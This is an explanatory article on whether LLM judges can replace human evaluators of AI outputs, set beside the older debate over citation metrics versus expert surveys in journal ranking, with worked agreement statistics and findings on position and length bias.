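# LLM judges as substitutes for human evaluators: lessons from citation metrics and expert surveys in journal ranking

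## What is being replaced in journal rankings and in AI evaluation

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted to score the outputs of AI systems or to choose the better of two. Developers use LLM judges in place of people who would otherwise read the answers and decide how good they are. Whether the model's scores can replace people's scores is a fairly new question, but it resembles an old one about journal rankings. Academics have ranked journals by quality for decades, partly because promotion committees and libraries consult the rankings. They either ask researchers for their opinion of each journal or count how often other papers cite its articles. Counting citations costs far less, so the old question is whether a citation score that correlates strongly with a survey of experts can replace the survey.

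Some researchers who have compared citation metrics with expert surveys of journals treat the two as substitutes, while others have found no relation between them. Even a high correlation is weaker evidence for substitution than it might seem, for reasons that depend on what each method measures.

Both fields call the cheap measure a surrogate. *Evaluating Journal Quality and the Association for Information Systems Senior Scholars' Journal Basket* (Lowry, Moody and colleagues, 2013) describes citation analysis as a "surrogate for journal quality". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes language models as "a surrogate for humans". Citation analysis is thus described as a substitute for quality itself, while language models are proposed as substitutes for the people who assess quality. The reference measure is the costly human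 measure against which researchers check a surrogate.

### How researchers rank journals

In an expert survey, researchers or practitioners rate a list of journals and the organisers average the ratings. For example, Serenko and Dohan (2011), in *Comparing the expert survey and citation impact journal ranking methods*, ranked 182 artificial intelligence journals. They picked 30 recent authors at random from nearly every journal, because a sample from one association or mailing list would favour that group's topics. They emailed 5,431 people, sent three reminders and received 873 usable replies, a response rate of 18%.

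For the survey's main question, respondents rated each journal's overall contribution to the field from 0 ("none") to 6 ("outstanding"), skipping journals they did not know. If four respondents give a journal 5, 4, 2 and 1, its score is 3.0. Serenko and Dohan circulated the list in five orders because people tire towards the end of 182 titles and one excellent journal can affect the rating of the next.

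A citation metric can be calculated without surveying anyone. The best known is the impact factor, which the data company Clarivate publishes every year. According to Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026), a journal's 2025 impact factor is the number of citations in 2025 to anything it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. Clarivate now leaves out citations that involve retracted papers, so if a journal published ten articles and received ten citations, two of which involve retracted papers, its impact factor is 8/10, or 0.8. Citations to editorials and letters count in the numerator, although the editorials and letters themselves do not count in the denominator.

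The physicist Hirsch proposed the h-index for individual scientists in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* in 2005, and Google Scholar applies it to journals. A journal's h-index is the largest number h such that at least h of its articles have at least h citations each. A journal with five articles cited 17, 9, 6, 3 and 2 times has an h-index of 3, because four articles have at least three citations but only three have at least four. One very highly cited article can raise a journal's impact factor a good deal but barely changes its h-index. However, a journal's lifetime h-index cannot fall, which favours old journals and those that publish a lot.

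### How people and language models rate AI outputs

Human evaluators either score outputs one by one or compare them in pairs. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students scored legal analyses that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had written about free-speech cases at the European Court of Human Rights. They rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly each step matched the court's own reasoning.

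Chatbot Arena, a public website that Zheng and colleagues describe, uses pairwise votes. A visitor puts the same question to two anonymous AI systems, votes for one of the answers, and then learns which systems wrote them. The site collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. The simplest way to rank systems from such votes is by win rate, which is 60% for a system that wins 12 of 20 comparisons. Many leaderboards instead use Elo ratings, a method from chess that also accounts for the strength of each opponent.

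The voters can be experts rather than casual visitors. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on real professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced members of each occupation to rank unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI systems and some by a human professional.

An LLM judge can follow any of these procedures. Zheng and colleagues distinguish pairwise comparison, where the model reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie; single-answer grading, where it scores one answer; and reference-guided grading, where the prompt also contains a reference solution. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 134 studies, in which the most common approach was to prompt an existing model rather than train one for the purpose.

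LLM judges already routinely replace human evaluators. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a 220-task version of GDPval in which a panel of judges makes the pairwise comparisons that OpenAI gave to human experts. In another of its tests, on long business projects, a panel of three LLM judges from different developers decides each verdict, to limit any bias towards outputs from a judge's own model family.

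The parts of the two cases line up as follows.

| | Journal ranking | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the ranking orders | Journal | AI system |
| Single item | Article | Output |
| Person who gives an opinion | Surveyed researcher | Human evaluator |
| Cheap score | Citation metric | LLM judge score |

The analogy between journal ranking and AI evaluation is inexact in places. For example, a surveyed researcher rates a whole journal at once, while a human evaluator usually rates one output at a time.

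### Why people want the substitute

The obvious reason to replace expert surveys with citation metrics is the time surveys take. The journal questionnaire took under ten minutes, so 873 replies took at most about 145 hours of researchers' time, and the organisers also had to find and chase more than 5,000 people. Opinions go stale, so someone has to repeat the survey. Clarivate, by contrast, calculates impact factors for thousands of journals from citation records it already keeps.

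Expert evaluation of AI takes even more time. In GDPval, a single comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks for every AI system. That is 1,980 comparisons per system, or roughly 2,000 hours of professional time if the experts made each one separately, and each new system requires a new set of comparisons.

By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 language models, ranging from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At the highest price, reading a question and two answers totaling 3,000 tokens costs 1.5 cents. Norman and colleagues gathered about 541,000 judgments in five weeks, far more than any panel of experts could make in that time.

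People also hope for a cleaner measurement. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that language models do not get tired or misread guidelines the way people do, but can amplify biases. Advocates of citation metrics similarly argued that the metrics were objective. But a citation count leaves out things an expert may know, such as how carefully a journal's editors handle peer review.

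### Three ways to measure agreement

Researchers mostly use a few standard statistics to compare a surrogate with its reference measure. Five journals from Serenko and Dohan's data illustrate how these statistics work. Each journal's rank among the five is in brackets.

| Journal | Survey score | h-index | 2009 impact factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning | 2.230 (1) | 148 (2) | 1.663 (4) |
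| Artificial Intelligence | 2.119 (2) | 186 (1) | 3.036 (1) |
| Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research | 2.044 (3) | 59 (4) | 1.981 (3) |
| AI Magazine | 1.494 (4) | 84 (3) | 1.018 (5) |
| IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine | 1.233 (5) | 9 (5) | 2.622 (2) |

Spearman's rho measures how far items move between two rankings. It runs from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). The calculation squares the difference between each journal's two ranks and adds up the squares. Between the survey and the h-index, four journals move by one place and one stays put, so the squares sum to 4. With n items and no ties, rho is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)), which gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Squaring makes one large displacement lower rho more than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

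Kendall's tau is based on whether two rankings put the same journal ahead in each pair. Five journals form ten pairs. The survey and the h-index agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, so tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. This is lower than rho for the same data, so a tau of 0.6 and a rho of 0.6 do not indicate the same level of agreement.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement on categories rather than ranks. Suppose a library wants to identify "top" journals, using either a survey score above 2 or an h-index above 100. The survey puts three of the five journals in the top group and the h-index puts two. The two measures agree on every journal except the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, so raw agreement is 80%. If the labels were unrelated, both measures would classify a journal as top 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time and as not top 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time, so they would agree 48% of the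 time by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which is (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score sharply. In Raina and colleagues' study, law students gave identical answers 97% of the time when asked whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but a version of kappa for three raters was only 0.14. Nearly every answer was "yes", so raters who said "yes" just as often without reading the text would also have agreed nearly always.

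Norman and colleagues report that LLM judges' 85% agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, a widely used set of 80 chatbot questions, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement probably explains only part of that gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common labels. A second likely cause is that the 85% leaves out comparisons that people had called a tie, which are the ones a judge most easily gets wrong.

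In the last column of the journal table, both rho and tau between the survey and the impact factor are exactly 0. IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine began in 2006, so it had little time to build up an h-index, but its few recent articles attracted many citations, and the impact factor covers only recent articles. The five journals in the table were hand-picked and exaggerate the contrast. Across all 182 journals, the h-index and the impact factor both correlate moderately with the survey. Still, readers can't check a claim that citations agree with experts unless they know which citation metric is meant.

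### Reliability and validity

Agreement statistics can assess either reliability or validity, depending on the data used. Reliability is how closely a measure's results agree when someone repeats it with other raters or at another time, and validity is how well the measure captures the quality it is meant to assess.

The journal survey's ranking varied little with respondents' seniority but much more with their specialty. Junior and senior researchers produced almost the same ranking, with a rho of 0.89. Rho was only 0.42 between specialists in robotics and specialists in language and vision systems, and the robotics researchers gave eight of their top nine places to robotics journals. A survey with a different mix of specialists would have produced a different ranking, which makes it harder to use this one as the standard for something else.

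An LLM judge can be very reliable and still have poor validity. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this in two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B. Both scored above 0.95 on test–retest reliability, which compares a judge's verdicts with its own on a second run. The researchers showed the models every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. The two models chose one position about 63% and 69% of the time.

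Several judges can also share an error. Raina and colleagues had three leading models from different developers rate the same legal analyses as the students. On thoroughness, the models agreed with one another much more than the students did (0.41 against 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters, corrected for chance), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute. That is a fair reading, though the students' low agreement makes it less certain. Their ratings bunched near the top of the scale and their average is mostly noise, so no judge could correlate strongly with it.

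Validity is the harder of the two to establish because nobody can directly observe the quality of a journal or an essay. Researchers instead check the surrogate against a reference measure, which may itself be unsound.

### What a substitute has to pass

As Calderon and colleagues point out, the usual statistics offer no established criterion for deciding whether an LLM can replace people. Studies have reached different conclusions even when a model's agreement with people was close to the level between people. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, and called LLM judges a promising alternative to human evaluation. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts, but still recommended using experts.

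Someone deciding whether to rely on a surrogate has five things to test:

1. Agreement: how closely the surrogate matches the reference measure, and how closely people match one another on the same task.
2. Level: whether the agreement holds for single articles or outputs (item-level agreement) or only for the ranking of journals or AI systems after averaging over many items (system-level agreement). A surrogate can do well on the second and badly on the first.
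3. Response to change: whether human ratings also rise when a developer alters an AI system and its judge score goes up. A correlation across existing systems does not guarantee it.
4. Behaviour as a target: whether the score keeps its meaning once people have a reason to raise it. Some journal editors, as Serenko and Dohan note, have made authors cite the journal as a condition of acceptance.
5. Choice of role: whether the surrogate should replace the human measure, sit beside it, or supply most of the scores while a small sample of human ratings corrects them. Serenko and Dohan would use surveys and citation metrics together, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* likewise recommends LLM judges as a complement to clinical experts.

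## How closely citation metrics have matched surveys of researchers

Two teams compared citation metrics with large surveys of researchers and reached opposite conclusions. Serenko and Dohan studied artificial intelligence journals and concluded in 2011 that neither method can replace the other. Lowry and colleagues studied journals in information systems, the field concerned with how organisations use computing, and concluded in 2013 that citation metrics can be "a complete, a less expensive, and a more efficient substitute" for expert assessment. The correlations they found were more similar than these conclusions suggest, and much of the disagreement comes from which journals each team compared and how exact a match it wanted.

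### Artificial intelligence journals

Serenko and Dohan compared their survey with a citation score that combines three Google Scholar indices: the h-index, the g-index (which gives more weight to very highly cited articles) and the hc-index (which gives more weight to recent ones). Spearman's rho between the survey and the combined score was 0.623. Each index on its own gave between 0.61 and 0.64, so the choice of index made little difference. The correlation with the impact factor, which only some of the journals had, was lower, at 0.508.

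With a rho of 0.62, a journal's two ranks can still differ greatly. On a list of 182 journals, it corresponds to a root-mean-square displacement (an average that gives extra weight to big moves) of about 46 places. Only five journals held the same position on both lists, and 15 moved by half the length of the list. *Chemometrics and Intelligent Laboratory Systems* ranked 45th by citations but 179th in the survey, while *IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine* ranked 149th by citations and 21st in the survey.

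The magazine was too young to have a high h-index. The chemometrics journal, by contrast, covers the statistics of chemical measurement, and such a journal can be excellent without contributing much to AI. The survey asked how much each journal contributed to the AI field, while citation counts include citations from chemists. The nine journals at the bottom of the survey were mostly specialised titles of this kind, and their average citation score was higher than that of the 36 journals just above them. So part of the mismatch arises because the survey and the citation score measured different things. That is a flaw in the citation score for someone who wants to know what matters to AI researchers, but not for someone interested in journal quality in general.

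Serenko and Dohan also sorted both lists into five tiers, containing about 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5% of the journals from top to bottom. Of the 182 journals, 87 (48%) were in the same tier on both lists. Tiers of these sizes would match 33% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.22. Agreement was much better at the top, where all nine of the survey's leading journals were in the top two citation tiers, whereas none of the survey's bottom nine was in the bottom citation tier.

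### Information systems journals

Lowry and colleagues analysed 2,420 survey responses from a population they estimated at about 8,350 active researchers. For citation metrics, they used several versions of the impact factor and the h-index, along with measures of how central each journal is in the network of citations between journals. The final analysis covered 21 journals.

In the scores that Lowry and colleagues list for those journals, the survey correlates with the h-index at a rho of 0.84 and with the impact factor at 0.70. Both figures are higher than those for AI journals (0.62 and 0.51), but three famous journals account for part of the agreement. Without them, rho falls to 0.75 for the h-index and 0.55 for the impact factor. The table shows how the survey and two of the metrics rank seven of the 21 journals.

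| Journal | Survey rank | h-index rank | Impact factor rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIS Quarterly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Information Systems Research | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Journal of Management Information Systems | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| European Journal of Information Systems | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| MIS Quarterly Executive | 9 | 19 | 14 |
| Journal of Information Technology | 11 | 8 (tied) | 3 |
| Electronic Commerce Research and Applications | 20 | 21 | 11 |

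The claim that citations can replace experts applies to tiers of journals, not to their exact ranks. Lowry and colleagues found that both methods produce very similar tiers, with the first three journals in the table at the top. If a promotion committee only wants to know whether an article appeared in one of those three, the h-index works as well as the survey. But if it is comparing a candidate who published in the *European Journal of Information Systems* with one who published in the *Journal of Information Technology*, the survey favours the first and the impact factor favours the second.

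The claim also depends on how Lowry and colleagues define quality. They accept that a journal's quality is not necessarily the same as its impact, and that it might include rigorous review, careful editing and accurate content. Because nobody knows quite how these lead to impact, they follow common practice and equate quality with impact and reputation "for pragmatic purposes". They use citations to measure impact and the survey to measure reputation, so the study tests whether researchers think well of the journals that attract citations. It doesn't test whether either measure identifies the journals with the most careful reviewing.

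The study's claims are more cautious in its appendices than in its abstract. According to the appendices, agreement between two methods supports both, but comparing only those two cannot show which is better. The appendices also report a growing view among specialists in journal ranking that it is best to combine citations with expert opinion. That view is hard to reconcile with calling citations a complete substitute.

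The researchers chose 21 journals from 140 candidates. They dropped 55, including 28 computer science journals, because they judged that these belonged mainly to another discipline. One of the 55 was *Management Science*, which had placed between second and fifth in six earlier rankings of outlets for information systems research.

Narrowing the list makes sense because citation habits differ between disciplines, so comparing citation counts across them is misleading. But it also removes the sort of journal that caused trouble in the AI study, where citations from other fields pushed one far above its place in the survey. And experts had to decide by hand which journals belonged before the citation metrics could stand in for the survey.

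### What happened with a longer list

Lowry and colleagues examined whether the evidence supported the "Basket", a list of eight journals that a group of senior scholars in the Association for Information Systems endorsed as the best in the field. Stewart and Cotton (2018), in *Does “Evaluating Journal Quality…” Support the Basket with Bibliometric Measures?*, repeated the citation analysis but not the survey, so their work tests only the citation half of the comparison. They used the same 21 journals and then a longer list of 73, which included most of the journals that the original study had left out because of their discipline.

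The Basket journals again scored higher than the other information systems journals in the original sample. On the longer list, however, the eight most cited journals outside the Basket averaged 1.95 standard deviations above the mean on a composite of six citation measures, compared with 0.25 for the Basket. The comparison favors those eight, since the top eight of 65 journals will always have high scores. Even so, the gap is so large that nobody could have identified the Basket from the longer list by counting citations.

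Stewart and Cotton also separated two measures that the original study had combined into one score: how many citations a journal receives from anywhere, and its centrality, meaning how closely citations tie it to the other journals in the sample. On the longer list, the two correlated at only 0.20. The *Academy of Management Review* scored 3.37 for citations and 0.56 for centrality, while the *Journal of the Association for Information Systems* scored 0.17 and 2.49. Which journal ranks higher depends on how much weight the analyst gives each measure, and citation data cannot determine the right weights. The *Journal of the Association for Information Systems* rose from sixth place in the original ranking to second when Stewart and Cotton measured citations and centrality differently and used the longer list.

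The replication also casts doubt on how repeatable some citation figures are. Lowry and colleagues had calculated from Google Scholar that 78% of recent citations to the *Journal of Information Technology* came from the journal itself, and suggested that it might not belong in the Basket. Stewart and Cotton used Web of Science instead and put the figure at about 8% for roughly the same period. Across all the journals, the two sets of self-citation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.03). When Stewart and Cotton recalculated Google Scholar citations per paper for eight journals within 24 hours, the figures for four had changed, one of them from 137.33 to 133.98.

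Stewart and Cotton conclude from trends in impact factors that the senior scholars' promotion of the Basket made its eight journals more prominent. Impact factors can rise for other reasons, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But the effect is plausible. If respected researchers announce that eight journals are the best, others may send their strongest work there and read and cite those journals more. Citation counts would then agree with expert opinion partly because expert opinion had influenced them.

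Basket journals do not dominate publishing in the field. Stewart and Cotton looked at 67 information systems researchers who had recently won promotion at research-intensive American universities. On average, 23% of their articles were in Basket journals. Nearly two thirds were in journals that Lowry and colleagues had excluded or never considered.

### Results from other fields

Serenko and Dohan summarise 23 earlier studies that compared expert opinion with citations. The results range from no relationship to near-perfect agreement.

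| Field | Raters | Journals | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergonomics | 130 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Clinical medicine | 151 with research training; 113 practising physicians | 9 | 0.83; 0.62 |
| Knowledge management | 233 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Ten research fields together | 298 | 58 | 0.74 |
| Environmental economics | 150 | 11 | 0.59 |
| Operations management | 177 | 39 | 0.48 |
| Social work | 556 | 38 | 0.45 |
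| Social sciences, rated by sociologists | 250 | 59 | 0.28 to 0.61 |
| Regional science | 740 | 70 | −0.12 to 0.08 |

The highest correlations mostly come from short lists of journals, which give imprecise estimates. With ten journals, an observed correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value between about 0.6 and 0.98. The result for regional science, the study of the economics and geography of regions, is harder to attribute to chance. With 70 journals, a correlation of −0.11 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.34 to 0.13, which excludes even a moderate positive relationship. Researchers' opinions and impact factors did agree on a core of five journals in that study.

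*In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2023) discusses a later systematic review of 18 such studies. The correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.84, on lists of 8 to 127 journals. Agreement was moderate or strong in business and health fields, such as management (0.77) and clinical neurology (0.67). It was close to zero in urban planning (0.02) and design (0.10), although the design study covered only eight journals.

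Thelwall and colleagues also describe a much larger comparison, which is less vulnerable to chance. It compared the grades experts gave 20,712 journals in Excellence in Research for Australia, a government exercise, with a citation metric that adjusts for each field's citation habits. The correlation was positive in all 27 broad fields and at least 0.5 in 23 of them. It ranged from 0.28 in the arts and humanities to 0.74 in dentistry and veterinary science.

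Citation metrics and surveys tend to agree less on journals whose main readers do not write papers, or whose subject is local. In one of the 23 earlier studies, British researchers rated journals in seven areas of biomedicine. Their ratings correlated moderately with impact factors in the more scientific areas and hardly at all in the practical ones. Citation databases do not record when a practitioner reads an article and changes how they work. In another study, information specialists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland were asked about the journals they used. The correlation between how often they read a regional journal and its impact factor was −0.17. Rankings of Taiwanese journals in the humanities and social sciences also differed widely from citation counts.

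Some disagreements between experts and citation metrics recur across surveys. In two separate studies of social work journals, experts ranked *Social Service Review* first, but it came 13th of 29 by h-index in one study and in the second quarter of the list by impact factor in the other. If the surveys were just noisy, different groups of raters would be unlikely to choose the same journal despite its lower citation ranking. The experts either saw a merit that citations don't measure or shared an attachment to a prestigious name, and the correlation between expert and citation rankings cannot show which.

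### Biases in the surveys

So far the survey has been the standard for judging citation metrics, but it has problems too, some of them large.

Familiarity with a journal may affect how researchers rate it. Serenko and Bontis (2011), in *What's familiar is excellent*, analysed ratings by 233 researchers in knowledge management, the study of how organisations create and share what they know. People who had published in a journal, or had reviewed or edited for it, rated it higher than people who had not. Ratings of a journal's contribution also correlated very strongly with how well respondents knew it. Serenko and Bontis interpret this as bias. They are probably partly right, but people also choose to write for and read journals they already think are good. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations.

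In the AI survey, journals that published more articles a year tended to score higher (rho = 0.39). Serenko and Dohan suggest that a larger journal has more readers, so more respondents know it. The top journal averaged 2.7 on a scale where 3 means "average", and more than half the journals scored below 0.6, where 1 means "marginal". If a journal got a zero from each respondent who skipped it as unfamiliar, that would explain the low scores, and the survey would partly measure how many people had heard of each journal.

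The order in which a survey lists journals also affects their ratings. For *First in, best dressed*, Serenko and Bontis (2013) gave 379 researchers a list of 25 journals in five different orders, and found that journals near the start tended to get higher scores than those near the end. Shuffling the list, as Serenko and Dohan did, stops the order from favouring the same journals every time.

Shuffling does not remove the effect of respondents' research interests, which was the largest effect in the AI survey. The Google Scholar citation score matched the language and vision specialists' ranking of AI journals better (0.567) than the robotics researchers' ranking did (0.42). This comparison somewhat favors citations, because only 74 robotics researchers replied and a small group's averages are noisy. Still, the low agreement between the two groups of experts makes a citation metric's agreement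 of 0.6 with experts look less deficient.

The bias varies between groups of researchers, so survey organisers cannot correct it by applying one standard adjustment to everybody's ratings. Serenko and Bontis (2018), in *A critical evaluation of expert survey-based journal rankings*, looked for it in surveys about knowledge management and eHealth, the use of computing in health care. It was very strong among researchers of intellectual capital (the value of a firm's knowledge and relationships) and absent in some other specialties. In eHealth, researchers with a management focus rated management journals higher than their clinical colleagues did, but the clinical researchers showed no such preference for clinical journals.

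Respondents' jobs may matter as well as their topics. In the clinical medicine study in the table, Saha, Saint and Christakis (2003) had two groups of American doctors rate the same nine journals. According to Serenko and Dohan's summary, impact factors correlated at 0.83 with the ratings of doctors who had trained in research and at 0.62 with those of practising physicians. With only nine journals, the gap could easily be due to chance. But it fits the results from practical areas of biomedicine, and it makes sense because researchers produce the citations that the impact factor counts, whereas a practising physician may value a journal for advice on treating patients. Journal surveys usually include few practitioners, so a good match between citations and a survey may be weak evidence of what practitioners would think.

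Some differences between respondents have little effect. In the AI survey, men and women produced similar rankings (0.90), as did Europeans and North Americans (0.90). Agreement with the citation score varied more by region. It was 0.67 for respondents in North America and 0.42 for those in the Middle East and Africa, though only 56 people there replied.

All the biases described so far can make citations and surveys disagree. The two can also agree for the wrong reason, because many respondents already know the impact factors. Thelwall and colleagues think impact factors probably influenced journals' reputations in most of the fields studied. *Dancing with the devil*, by Serenko and Bontis, reports a survey of 463 management researchers, of whom 37% said they personally used journal ranking lists and 33% said their institutions did. Some of those lists draw on citation data.

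The experts who assigned the Australian grades took impact factors into account, which can inflate the correlation between the grades and citation metrics. For AI journals, the grades correlated at 0.56 with the impact factor but at only 0.36 with the opinions in Serenko and Dohan's separate survey of experts. The experts' use of impact factors probably contributed to the high correlations in the comparison of 20,712 journals, which used the same grades.

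### What a biased survey can settle

Random noise in the AI survey explains very little of why its correlation with citations was only moderate (0.623). The close match between junior and senior researchers (0.89) suggests that the survey ranking is fairly stable when the respondents change but the mix of specialties stays similar. A standard correction for noise divides the observed correlation by the square root of the survey's reliability. If the reliability is 0.89 and the citation score has no random error, the correction raises the correlation from 0.623 to about 0.66. Most of the gap between 0.62 and 1 must therefore come from systematic differences between what the survey measures and what citations measure.

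Those differences could come from bias in the survey. Even a perfect measure of journal quality would disagree with a survey in which robotics researchers favoured robotics journals and everyone favoured journals they had written for. A correlation of 0.62 with such a survey therefore does not prove that citations are a bad measure, and Serenko and Dohan's case against substitution is weaker than it appears. They show that replacing the survey with citations would change the ranking a great deal, but not that it would make the ranking worse.

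Citation metrics also have systematic errors, such as missing a journal's value to practitioners, and these would lower the correlation just as the survey's faults would. The correlation alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from each, so the survey's faults are no evidence that citations are any better.

High correlations are also ambiguous, because the two measures can share a bias. Journals that publish more are more familiar to respondents and have more articles that could count towards their h-index. Respondents who consult impact factors before forming an opinion will agree with them. Each suspected shared cause needs checking, since some turn out not to matter. Age, for example, explains little of the agreement between the survey and the h-index for AI journals. Older journals had much higher h-indices (a rho of 0.61) and slightly higher survey scores (0.25), but holding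 age constant only reduces the correlation between the two measures from 0.615 to about 0.60.

The solution is a third measure that depends on neither reputation nor citations. One candidate would be ratings of individual articles by people who did not know which journal had published them. National research assessments in Britain and Italy partly meet this standard, since their reviewers judge individual articles.

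## Measuring how far an LLM judge agrees with human evaluators

AI developers can have people rate single outputs without telling them which system wrote each one. Most journal surveys did not use blind ratings like these. Because reputation has little influence on blind ratings, they are a better reference measure for an LLM judge than a survey is for a citation metric. The agreement a study reports still depends heavily on who the raters were and which outputs they saw.

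### How to run the comparison

The raters should be the people whose opinion the judge will replace, such as casual users if a company wants to know which chatbot they enjoy, or doctors if it wants to know whether medical advice is sound. Experts may also need practice. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study of 54 LLM judges, required raters to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks before the real rating began.

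The outputs used to measure agreement should come from the systems the judge will compare, because easy comparisons inflate agreement. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two systems were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. *SABER-Math* (2026), a test of search systems for mathematics, reports 78% agreement overall and 86% for documents at least 50 places apart in the final ranking.

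*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) gives an extreme case. In entity alignment, the task of deciding whether entries in two databases describe the same thing, the scores of three LLM judges correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.92. But people gave matching pairs an average of 9.8 and non-matching pairs an average of 1.9, so any judge that could tell the two groups apart would get a high correlation. Among the matching pairs alone, the correlation with some prompts was only 0.23 to 0.41. Three famous journals similarly raised the correlation between citations and the information systems survey. A developer choosing between two good systems needs to know how well the judge agrees with people on close comparisons.

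Several people should rate each output independently. With only one rating, nobody can tell whether a disagreement is the judge's mistake or the rater's, and the judge's agreement with people can't be compared with people's agreement with each other. The raters should not see the systems' names or the judge's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed participants a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, the participants called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. Ratings made after seeing the judge's verdict would therefore exaggerate agreement.

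If the task is to compare two answers, human evaluators should see them in random order, and the LLM judge should see each pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie.

The last step is to report agreement with its margin of error. The 78% in *SABER-Math* comes from 200 comparisons, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 83%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many comparisons.

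Measured agreement also depends on the choice of statistic. Han, Titericz and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores could have a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a kappa of only 0.45. Scoring every answer lower by the same amount doesn't matter if the scores are only used to rank systems, but it does if a system has to reach a certain score before release.

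### The early case for LLM judges

LLM judges became popular largely because of two results from 2023 and 2024. In one of them, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers that six AI systems gave to the MT-Bench questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Guessing among the three options (either answer or a tie) would give 33%.

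GPT-4 could agree with people more often than they agreed with each other without being a better judge. If 90% of people prefer one of two answers, a judge that picks that answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that reliably picks the more popular answer will always agree with people at least as often as they agree with each other.

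The other result came from AlpacaEval, an automated test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline system. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlpacaEval's ranking of systems had a Spearman's rho of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which rose to 0.98 after correcting for answer length. Hardly any citation metric has agreed that closely with an expert survey, and a developer could get the AlpacaEval ranking without recruiting voters.

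Both results date from a time when chatbots differed widely in quality. The six systems on MT-Bench ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, an early open model that won at most 15% of its comparisons in any question category. Almost any sensible judge would rank GPT-4 above LLaMA-13B.

### Position, length and style

Even the studies that made LLM judges popular found that features unrelated to quality could sway the judges' verdicts. Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showing the judges each pair of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and an early version of Claude for 24%. This is a hard test, since even people sometimes can't tell such answers apart.

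Swapping the order stops a judge from favouring whichever system comes first, just as shuffling the list did in journal surveys. But each verdict that flips becomes a tie, so a less consistent judge decides fewer comparisons.

To test whether judges favor longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded version before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. But on AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge could still be very sensitive to length. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own normal answers. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. Some of the extra detail may have been useful,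 so the difference may not all be bias, but it is larger than the gap between many systems on the leaderboard.

Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three things:

log-odds of winning = difference between the two systems + effect of length + effect of the instruction's difficulty

The length term depends on how much longer one answer is than the other, and it levels off for very large differences. After fitting the regression to a system's results, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. The new figure estimates how often the system would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. The GPT-4 model's corrected win rate varied only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The correction raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's,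 from 29.0% to 40.4%.

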